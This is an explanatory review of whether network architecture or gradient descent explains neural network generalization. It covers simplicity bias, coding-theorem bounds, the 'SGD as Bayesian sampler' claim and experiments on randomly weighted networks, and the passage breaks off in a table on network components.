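# Does architecture or gradient descent explain why neural networks generalize? Simplicity bias and the claim that SGD is a Bayesian sampler

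## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network gives the right answers on a collection of examples, but users want it to give the right answers on new examples too. Modern networks usually do, even though they tend to have far more weights than training examples and could fit those examples in countless ways that would fail on all others. Why training finds a solution that works on new examples is still an open question in deep learning theory. Some researchers credit the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections chosen before training. They argue that randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions, so almost any method of fitting the data would also end at a simple function. Others credit the training method, which is nearly always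 some form of gradient descent.

### Training and testing

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train a network on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. The training error is the share of the 50,000 that the trained network misclassifies, and the test error is the same measure for the 10,000. A network generalizes well when its test error is close to its training error.

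Training starts from random weights. A loss function boils the network's mistakes on the training set down to one number, and the gradient of that number shows how it would change if each weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many times over. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the field, writes a single step as

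θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η∇L(θ_(t−1)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves work by estimating the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. The number of examples is the batch size, and a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate. Any procedure of this kind is an optimizer.

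A network is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit its training data in many ways, including ways that predict badly on new data. An interpolating network makes no errors on its training data. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes the learner end at one of the functions that fit rather than another.

### A network that can memorize

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the puzzle its modern form. They used SGD to train a small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1,649,402 weights, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They switched off the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. The network got every training image right and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might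 be labelled a truck, and trained again with the same settings. The network again got every training image right, but only 9.78% of the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions a learner can end up with is sufficiently inflexible. A learner that fits random labels is about as flexible as possible, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that counting only the functions SGD reaches, rather than all those the architecture can express, doesn't help, because SGD itself fitted the random labels. The precautions don't explain much either, since switching them back on raised the test score on real labels by only about three points.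 Many functions fit the real labels, so something must lead training to one that also predicts well.

The experiment cannot show where the tie-break comes from, since both runs used the same architecture and optimizer. Another result from the same study offers a little evidence. A plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights also fitted the real labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on the test images. The architecture evidently has a large effect on which fitting function training produces. But SGD trained both networks, though at different learning rates, so the preference for good functions could come from the combination of architecture and optimizer.

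An optimizer can by itself choose among solutions that fit the training data equally well. Zhang and colleagues show this for a linear model, which predicts by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data. If SGD starts with every weight at zero, each update adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the fitting solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. This doesn't show that small weights lead to good prediction. When Zhang and colleagues applied a method of this kind to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error but increased the size of the solution from about 220 to 390.

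### From weights to functions

Training changes a network's weights, but its predictions depend only on the function those weights compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, put the link between weights and functions at the centre of the debate. Their parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

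Experiments need a finite definition of "function". Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, identify a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test images, typically 100 images in two classes. That still leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that agree perfectly on the training set.

Now draw the weights at random, as one does before training. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that they compute the function f. In symbols,

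P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ,

where M is the parameter-function map, P_par is the distribution from which the weights come, and the bracket equals 1 if θ computes f and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the share of weight space that computes f, which people in this debate call the volume of f. Strictly, then, the prior belongs to an architecture together with a way of drawing weights, and "the architecture" is shorthand for the pair. The shorthand is mostly harmless. Mingard and colleagues report that reasonable choices of distribution make little difference for one common type of network, though *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) contains cases in which a wider spread of weights makes complex functions much more probable.

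The *Bayesian posterior*, P_B(f|S), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, given that they fit the training set S. Bayes' rule connects it to the prior:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For a function that fits, Bayes' rule therefore gives a posterior probability of P(f)/P(S). Since P(S) is the same for every function, if f and g both fit and f has a thousand times the prior probability of g, it also has a thousand times the posterior probability. Conditioning on the data rules out the functions that fail and keeps the rest in the proportions set by the architecture. One can sample this posterior, very slowly, by guess-and-check, which means drawing random weights until a draw fits.

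Nobody trains networks that way in practice, so we also need the *optimizer distribution*, P_OPT(f|S), which is the probability that training from a random start ends at f. It is written P_SGD(f|S) for SGD. Mingard and colleagues estimate it by training between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random starts and counting how often each function turns up. They normally stop each copy at the end of the first pass through the data that leaves no training errors. The optimizer distribution depends on how much of weight space leads to f once training begins. The definitions don't make it equal to the posterior, which depends on how much of weight space already computes f.

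### A toy example

As a made-up example, suppose a network has only ten possible weight settings, all equally likely at the start. It labels each of two pictures "cat" or "other". The first picture is the training set and the second is the test set, and both show cats. Four functions are possible. Four weight settings produce each of the two simple functions, which give both pictures the same label. One setting produces each of the other two.

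| Answers (training picture, test picture) | Settings | Prior | Fits? | Posterior | Optimizer 1 | Optimizer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 4 | 0.4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| cat, other | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| other, other | 4 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| other, cat | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the ten settings fit the training picture, so P(S) is 0.5, and the posterior probabilities are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The odds between the two functions that fit are still four to one, as they were in the prior. Weights drawn at random from those that fit the training picture get the test picture wrong 20% of the time.

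If we train from all ten starts instead, the five that already fit stay where they are, four at "cat, cat" and one at "cat, other". The other five have to move, and even with the same architecture and prior, where they go depends on the optimizer. Optimizer 1 changes as little as it can, correcting the answer to the training picture and leaving the other answer alone. It moves the four "other, other" starts to "cat, other" and the one "other, cat" start to "cat, cat". Each fitting function ends up with five of the ten starts, and the chance of a test error rises to 50%. Optimizer 2 moves all five to "cat, cat", and the chance of a test error falls to 10%. An optimizer that moved four of the five to "cat, cat" and one to "cat, other" would match the posterior exactly.

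### Three claims that come apart

The case for the architecture consists of three claims, and arguments about it go wrong quickly when people run them together.

- **Claim A:** the prior favours simple functions.
- **Claim B:** SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.
- **Claim C:** the architecture therefore explains why networks generalize, and the optimizer adds only small corrections.

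All three claims already appear in the 2018 paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues, with different degrees of confidence. They support A with theory and with samples of random networks, and define "simple" by Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces the function. They assume B, and call the assumption informal: "Stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region close to uniformly." They offer some early tests of it and say that it needs much more work. They are boldest about C, calling the bias towards simple functions the fundamental source of generalization and saying that most of the practical tricks that improve networks add a few percent of accuracy each.

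Mingard and colleagues focused their paper on B, but they also sharpened C by separating two questions. The first is why overparameterized networks generalize at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the data predict badly. The second is how to make a network that already generalizes do somewhat better. They attribute the answer to the first question mainly to the architecture and allow that the optimizer matters to the second. They call the optimizer's influence a second-order effect, small compared with that of the prior. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that showing a better optimizer cuts test error by a point or two does not challenge C.

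A can hold without B. In the toy example, the prior favours the simple functions throughout, but Optimizer 1 removes that advantage. Even strong evidence that random networks compute simple functions therefore does not show that trained networks do.

B can also hold without the strong form of C, for two reasons. First, if the test picture had shown a dog, an optimizer that matched the posterior perfectly would be wrong 80% of the time, because the simple function would be the wrong one. A and B therefore lead to good generalization only with the added assumption that real problems have simple answers, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no known theorem establishes this. Second, B only requires the optimizer to match the posterior "roughly". Posterior probabilities in real experiments can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and on that scale odds of four to one and nine to one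 look the same. Yet Optimizer 2, at nine to one, makes half as many test errors as the posterior, and whether that difference counts as small depends on what one wants to explain.

The main proponents of the architecture explanation are Valle Pérez, Mingard, Louis and their co-authors, along with Chiang and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that good solutions take up more volume than bad ones. Most recently, in *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) ask whether optimizers need special abilities, and prove that randomly chosen weights that fit the data can generalize when a smaller network could explain the data. Their theorem is about the posterior and does not settle B.

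Vardi's survey sets out the opposing view, that gradient-based training is itself biased toward solutions that generalize. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, add that the choice of optimizer changes what kind of solution a network reaches, in ways that test error on the same task may not reveal. The most direct experimental challenge comes from Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Using very small training sets, they found that widening a network improves generalization when SGD trains it but has almost no effect for randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to up to 600 training images and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally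 shrank as the training set grew.

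## The argument from algorithmic information theory

Algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in individual objects, gives a reason to expect Claim A, that the prior favours simple functions, without sampling any networks. If a simple procedure turns random settings into outputs and one output comes up very often, that output must have a short description, because one can describe it as a common product of the procedure. Complex outputs have no short description, so no single complex output can come up often. This argument applies to many systems besides neural networks.

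### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be output by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

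The definition assumes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones. Also, no general method can compute K(x), because it would have to determine which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no method can always do this.

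Now suppose we write programs by flipping coins. Any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the shortest program for x alone gives x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs can output x too, and one might expect them to add a lot. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that they add at most a constant factor. This is the coding theorem:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

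Here P(x) is the probability that a random program outputs x, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on x. The right-hand side makes complex strings improbable. The left-hand side, which makes simple strings probable, does not carry over to neural networks.

### A bound for ordinary maps

A neural network's parameter-function map returns a function for every setting of the weights after a fixed amount of computation, so the network is not a universal computer. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of the coding theorem for maps of this kind. Let M be a map with a finite space of settings of size n, and let P(x) be the probability that a random setting produces the output x.

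1. Given M and n, a short program can run M on every setting and count how often each output appears. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program and ignores its running time.
2. From these counts the program can build a code that gives common outputs short code words. In the code that Dingle and colleagues use, x gets a code word of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits. An output that one setting in 1,024 produces gets about 11 bits.
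3. The program and the code word together pick out x. So K(x|M,n), the complexity of x for someone who already has M and n, is at most −log₂P(x) + O(1).
4. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|M,n)+O(1)).
5. Someone who lacks M and n needs at most about K(M) + K(n) further bits to describe x. If the map is simple, that is little beside the complexity of a typical output, and K(x) can take the place of K(x|M,n).

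One problem remains, which is that nobody can compute K(x). Dingle and colleagues replace it with an approximation K̃(x), based on how well a compression algorithm shortens x, and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b, that depend on the map but not on x. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to networks, the bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b).

(The 2018 paper has −b, which only changes the sign convention.) This last step is a working assumption, not a theorem. Dingle and colleagues set the constants without data by taking b ≈ 0 and a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max(K̃), where N_O is the number of possible outputs. The limit for the most complex outputs is then 1/N_O, the average probability of an output.

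They tested the bound on systems outside machine learning, including RNA folding, a model of the biological clock, a financial trading model and a model of plant growth. For the clock, they drew a million random settings of its 15 parameters and recorded whether the concentration of a protein was rising or falling at 50 moments. Half of the settings produced just 2% of the outputs. Most of the output probabilities were within a factor of ten or a hundred of the bound, which is close given that the probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

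### Why networks should qualify

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets all five of the bound's conditions, though they are less confident about the one on pseudorandom outputs.

| Condition | Why it matters | The case for networks |
|---|---|---|
| The map is simple | A complex map could make particular complex outputs common | A short recipe describes it: read the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate every input |
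| Far more settings than outputs | Otherwise probabilities have little room to differ | Overparameterized networks have many weight settings per function |
| Many outputs | Small systems blur the pattern | Even small networks can compute enormous numbers of functions |
| The map is nonlinear | Linear maps show no bias | Networks are nonlinear |
| Few pseudorandom outputs | Compression mistakes them for complex ones | Networks should not be able to imitate a good random-number generator |

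The outputs also have to vary widely in complexity, or the limit would be much the same for all of them. Functions meet this condition, since a typical function of n binary inputs takes 2^n bits to write down and the simplest take only a few. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the length of the recipe for the map grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it is far shorter than the description of a typical function.

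*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) explains that the argument requires a simple map, because an arbitrarily complex one could pair any complexity with any probability. Dingle and colleagues built an example that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s and records which results are negative. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The table takes 1,024 bits to write down and an output only 32, so the details of the table determine which outputs are common. When they built similar tables by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared only if the row was very simple.

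That map looks a lot like one layer of a network with random weights, but the resemblance doesn't rule networks out. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the random input, and only the architecture is part of M.

The derivation also assumes finitely many, equally likely weight settings, whereas theorists usually treat weights as continuous and draw them from a normal distribution. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because computers store weights to finite precision, and Valle Pérez and colleagues note that any distribution with a simple description would work in place of equal probabilities.

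### An example with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the argument on networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for its output on each input in numerical order. That makes 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which makes 2,001 weights, counting the thresholds. At 32 bits per weight, it takes about 64,000 bits to specify a setting of the weights but only 128 to specify a function, so many settings must produce the same function.

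K̃ here is a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which breaks a string into "words" by looking for repeats of what came before. It is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂(128) = 7. The two constant strings are a special case, with K̃ = 7. For this example, assume that b = 0 and that the most irregular strings break into 23 words, which gives them a complexity of 161. The formula then gives a = 128/161, or about 0.8.

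| Function | String of answers | K̃ | Upper limit on P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 128 zeros | 7 | 2^(−5.6), about 0.02 |
| Copy the first input | 64 zeros, then 64 ones | 21 | 2^(−16.7), about 0.00001 |
| No pattern | irregular | 161 | 2^(−128), about 3 × 10^(−39) |

The limit for the constant function is about 7 × 10^36 times the limit for the patternless one. If the actual probabilities were anywhere near these limits, the prior would be extremely biased towards simple functions. In samples of random networks of this size, the most probable functions are in fact simple.

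The bound does not include the number of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that once a network can express all the functions, adding weights should make little difference to P(f). If so, that would help explain why overparameterized networks don't get worse at predicting as they grow.

### A map can obey the bound and have no bias

If the network had no bias, and each of the 2^128 functions had a probability of 2^(−128), every row of the table would still satisfy the bound. The limits for the simple functions would be far above their actual probabilities.

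Mingard and colleagues accept this point. They hold that the bound does not force a map to be biased, but does determine the direction of any bias. They are right about the direction, since any function with a probability far above average has to be simple. But the theoretical case for Claim A then depends on the map for neural networks being biased, which the theory doesn't establish.

The five conditions don't supply it either. A machine that reads 64,000 random bits, uses the first 128 as its answers and ignores the rest is simple and very redundant, yet it gives every function the same probability. This machine is linear, but a nonlinear version has the same property. If the machine also reverses the third answer whenever the first two are both 1, it becomes nonlinear, and all functions remain equally likely because the change only shuffles them among themselves.

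Later work has not closed this gap. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) still treats the question of which systems will show the bias as open. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) includes deep neural networks among the systems that show it, but bases this on observation.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) points out that the argument from algorithmic information theory presupposes bias. The paper proves bias by analysing the network itself, in the simplest case of a single-layer network (a perceptron) with no threshold. If the perceptron has n binary inputs and symmetrically distributed random weights, the number of input combinations it labels 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. Only one function labels none of them 1,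 so with seven inputs that function has a probability of 1/128. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be 1/2^128.

### Simple functions with little volume

The bound is also only an upper limit, so it rules out complex functions with large volume but not simple functions with small volume. For example, the exclusive-or of the first two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its string is 32 zeros, 64 ones and 32 zeros, which breaks into four words, so its complexity is only 28. But no setting of a perceptron's weights computes this function, so its volume is zero.

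Deeper networks can compute exclusive-or, but the same difficulty arises in other forms. A program can repeat an operation a billion times with a loop a few characters long. A feed-forward network sends its input through each layer once, so unless there is a shortcut, it needs extra layers or neurons to perform the repetitions. A function with a very short program may therefore need an enormous network, and it may have no volume in any network of ordinary size. Copying a long binary number poses a milder version of the problem. The rule "each output digit equals the matching input digit" is short, but a fully connected network cannot encode it once for all digits and needs a suitable set of weights for each digit.

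The example with seven inputs is too small to show this problem. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a network with l hidden layers, each of width n + 2^(n−1−log₂l) + 1, can compute every function of n binary inputs. With two layers, this width is exactly 40 for seven inputs and more than 10^29 for a hundred. The formula gives a sufficient width, not a necessary one, but simple counting shows that no network of practical size can compute most functions of a hundred inputs.

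Dingle and colleagues reported in 2018 that many simple outputs are rare, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* treats the abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias. Their fuller answer is a statistical lower bound, worked out in detail in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019). Outputs whose probability is below their upper limit by a factor of 2^Δ or more have a total probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), again up to an unknown constant factor. With Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%. The bound holds because each of these outputs has a probability of at most 2^(−Δ) times its limit, and the limits for all outputs add up to no more than a constant. In tests on eight maps, including a two-layer neural network, the total probability fell roughly as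 predicted as Δ increased.

Dingle and colleagues also explain where the rare simple outputs come from. If only a few settings produce a simple output, one can describe any of those settings briefly by naming the output and then giving the setting's place on a short list. The settings must therefore be unusually regular, and randomly drawn settings seldom are. In one RNA example, two folded shapes had the same complexity, but one was 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer shape contained several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to make, and only specially ordered sequences folded into it. They suggest that simple but improbable outputs are, in general, patterns that are hard for a particular map to produce.

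This is a good account of what a random draw will look like, but a much weaker answer to the objection, because the lower bound covers outputs that are likely to be drawn, not an output chosen in advance. Dingle and colleagues say explicitly that outputs of a given complexity need not all lie near the limit. In machine learning, the task determines the function in advance. If the rule behind the data is simple but the architecture is bad at producing it, neither bound guarantees it any volume.

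The lower bound doesn't close the earlier gap either, because a network with no bias would also satisfy it. Almost every function drawn from such a network would be complex and have a probability of 2^(−128), which is already close to the upper bound for a complex function. The lower bound allows a small fraction of draws to fall far below the upper bound, and the rare draws of simple functions would fit within that fraction.

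### Constants, compression and the role of the architecture

The derivation ignores constants that may be large in practice. In the example, it assumes that the description of the map is short compared with a function of 128 bits. Few programming languages could describe a two-layer network in 128 bits, which is the size of sixteen characters of ordinary text. The theory becomes rigorous only as the functions grow very long. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that the bound holds well outside the range where anyone can prove it, as often happens in physics. The bound's success with small systems supports the conjecture, but nobody has fully explained why it works there.

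The bound also depends on how complexity is scaled. For small systems, the 2019 paper stretches K̃ to run from 0 to log₂(N_O), which is 128 here. With that scale, a becomes 1, and the limit for the constant function rises from 0.02 to 1, which is no restriction. The limit for copying the first input rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. The ranking of the functions doesn't change, and the gap between simple and complex ones remains enormous. So the bound predicts the overall shape of the prior better than the probability of any one function.

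Compression is also an imperfect stand-in. The digits of π have a short program, but Lempel–Ziv compression detects no pattern in them. The condition about pseudorandom outputs is meant to exclude such cases, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call it perhaps the least understood of the five. To argue that networks meet it, they point out, among other evidence, that no function in their samples was both probable and complex by the Lempel–Ziv measure. But the bound also predicts this, so the observation can hardly count as both support for the assumption and a successful test of the theory.

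They have a better reply to the worry about compression, because they also tried other measures of complexity. One was the length of a simplified logical formula for the function, and two others measured how often the answer changes when one or two inputs are flipped. Probability fell with complexity on these measures too. This makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one compression algorithm, though it doesn't show that the prior favours short programs in general. The parity function, which answers 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has a very short program. But flipping any single input changes its answer, so a measure of sensitivity ranks it among the most complex functions. A prior that favoured only functions with similar answers for similar inputs would appear to favour simplicity on most of these measures and still give parity little probability.

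The bound also explains little about why one architecture generalizes better than another. As Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out, it depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network. The architecture affects it only through a and b, which is why the argument can cover RNA and trading models as well as networks. For instance, the Inception network and the fully connected network that Zhang and colleagues trained both have simple parameter-function maps, so the argument gives no reason to expect the large gap between their test scores.

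## What randomly weighted networks compute

Algorithmic information theory predicts that any strong bias in the prior will favour simple functions, but it doesn't show that neural networks have such a bias. The direct way to test for one is to draw random weights many times and record which functions the network computes.

### Ten billion random draws

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with the seven-input network from the earlier example, whose hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a threshold, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. They drew the weights from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, taking ten billion samples from one distribution and ten million from each of the others.

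If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about 10^(−19). Instead, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies followed a version of Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O).

Here r is the rank and N_O is the number of possible functions, 2^128, so ln N_O is about 89. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the weight distribution barely changed the curve.

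Extended to the last rank, the formula gives probabilities from about 1% for the most common function to about 3 × 10^(−41) for the rarest, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^(−10). The formula may also underestimate the probability of the most common function. When Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* with 10,000 draws and inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the draws.

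Under Zipf's law, every tenfold increase in rank adds 2.6% of the total probability, so the hundred million most common functions would account for only about a fifth of all draws. If the law holds at every rank, a typical random network computes a function that is very rare, though still vastly more probable than the average function.

To see whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity, the word-counting measure K̃ from the earlier example. Each word is the shortest stretch that the algorithm can't copy from what came before. The function that returns its last input has the output string 0101…, which contains only three words (0, 1, and one long copy of the pattern) and so has a complexity of 21. The measure depends somewhat on the order of the inputs, but they judge the effect negligible for a simple order such as the numerical one.

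In 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The plots omit functions that came up only once, because each would get an estimated probability of 10^(−8) however rare it really was.

### A test on photographs

Counting how often each function appears doesn't work for larger problems, because hardly any function appears twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They drew 250 random settings of the weights and recorded how the network labelled the photographs with each.

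They estimated the probability of each labelling from the *neural network Gaussian process* (NNGP), the distribution over functions that a randomly weighted network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They had checked this approximation on ten images of handwritten digits, few enough that they could count how often each labelling occurred. The NNGP's predictions agreed closely with the frequencies from ten million random draws of a fully connected network's weights.

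They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the share of inputs for which the network gives a different answer on some other input within a set distance. For binary inputs, they set this distance at one bit. Labellings with a low ratio had much higher probability.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with seven inputs. The probabilities are estimates, and the ratio measures a function's smoothness, which is only loosely related to the length of its shortest program. The ratio also can't distinguish a smooth function from a nearly constant one, since a network that gives almost every photograph the same label will have very few critical samples.

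### The perceptron theorem

A perceptron without a threshold multiplies each bit of its input by a weight and answers 1 if the total is positive. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that when the weights are random, the number of n-bit inputs it labels 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Part of the bias comes from this even spread. The proof requires each weight to be equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the weights' sizes and the other weights' signs, and treats the random draw of the weights as having two stages.

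1. Draw the sizes of the weights, and then their signs. All 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely.
2. Let A be the set of positive weights, and take any input. Change A by removing every weight in A whose input is 1 and adding every weight outside A whose input is 1. Call the new set C. The perceptron's total for this input equals the sum of the sizes in A minus the sum of the sizes in C.
3. The perceptron therefore answers 1 exactly when C has a smaller sum than A. Each possible set C comes from exactly one input, so the number of inputs labelled 1 is the number of sets with a smaller sum than A.
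4. That number is A's place in a list of all 2^n sets in order of their sums, counting from zero. Different patterns of signs give different sets and so different places. (Exact ties have probability zero.)

For example, if the two weights have sizes 1 and 2, the possible sums are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If only the larger weight is positive, A has a sum of 2. Two sets have smaller sums, so the perceptron labels two inputs 1.

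By contrast, if a function is chosen at random from all 2^128, each of its outputs is an independent coin flip, so the number of 1s is nearly always close to 64, with a standard deviation of about 5.7.

| Inputs labelled 1, out of 128 | Random perceptron | Function chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 3 × 10^(−39) |
| 12 or fewer | 10% | 8 × 10^(−23) |
| Exactly 64 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 53 to 75 | 18% | 96% |

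Because probability is spread evenly over counts, it is spread very unevenly over functions. The function that labels no inputs 1 has probability 1/128, but a perceptron can compute seven functions that label exactly one input 1, so they average 1/896 each. Near the middle of the range, a great many functions share the 1/128 for each count. Lopsided functions, which give nearly every input the same answer, are therefore individually much more probable than balanced ones. They also have short descriptions, because a description only has to list the exceptions.

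The theorem depends on how the inputs are coded. If they are −1 and 1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the perceptron's total, so the perceptron labels exactly half of the input combinations 1 and has no preference for lopsided functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues call this a singular exception. They prove that adding ReLU layers to a very wide network without thresholds never makes its answers more evenly split on average, and nearly always makes them less so, whatever the inputs. In their experiments with seven inputs, the preference for lopsided functions returned quickly as they added layers. With many layers, the probability of each of the two constant functions approached one half.

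### Networks that ignore small changes

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied how many bits of an n-bit input one must flip to change the answer of a very wide ReLU network with random weights. They proved that when n is large, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If one flips bits in random order instead, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3.

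For n = 1,000, these figures are about 5 and 333 flips, compared with 1 and 2 for a function chosen at random from all possible functions.

A rough calculation explains the second figure. The network computes a number, then converts it to a yes or no. Across random networks, this number has some variance Q. In a ReLU network, flipping one input bit changes the number by a random amount with a variance of at most about 4Q/n. If the changes are independent, h flips produce a total change with a variance of 4hQ/n. This variance reaches Q, which is large enough to reverse the answer, when h is about n/4. Simulations of networks with two hidden layers matched the constant in the square-root formula to within 1.5%.

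Parity has a short program, but the probability that a randomly weighted network computes it is exponentially small in n. De Palma and colleagues conclude that functions robust to changes in their inputs are likely, but that not all simple functions are. This confirms the earlier worry about parity, and "simplicity bias in the prior" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what they proved.

### Activation functions and the size of the weights

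All of these results concern ReLUs or perceptrons, and they depend heavily on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output. Yang and Salman repeated the seven-input experiment with erf, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, like tanh. As they increased the variance of the weights, repeated functions became rarer. At a variance of 4, all 10,000 draws gave different functions.

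The absence of repeats doesn't show that the prior is unbiased. A function with a probability of one in a million, about 10^32 times the average, would probably not appear twice in 10,000 draws. Yang and Salman's stronger evidence comes from the NNGP. They split functions into components by degree. The component of degree 0 is constant, those of degree 1 depend on single inputs, those of degree 2 on products of two inputs, and so on up to degree 7, which is parity. They calculated how much each degree contributes to the variance of a random network's output.

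For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the constant component contributed more than 80%. For an erf network with 32 layers, a weight variance of 4 and no thresholds, all the components of odd degree had exactly equal strength and the others were zero. Such a network always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, and it is equally likely to compute any of the 2^64 functions with that symmetry. Parity on seven inputs is therefore as probable as copying one input, so Claim A, that the prior favours simple functions, is false for this network.

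Mingard, Skalse and colleagues reply that these settings lie deep in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* adds that ReLU networks have no such regime in the same sense, and that people don't usually train networks with these settings. This is a fair defence of Claim A for ordinary networks, but it also implies that the bias depends on the network's design, and that a simple parameter-function map is not enough to produce it.

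### Which components produce the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined common network components one at a time. They gave each random network two numerical inputs, evaluated it on a grid of points, and treated the results as a greyscale picture. One measure of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture, weighted by each wave's strength, which is low for a smooth gradient and high for television static. They also used Lempel–Ziv complexity and the degree of polynomials fitted to the picture, and the measures correlated closely.

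| Change to the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| More neurons per layer | None |
| More layers or larger weights, with ReLU | Almost none |
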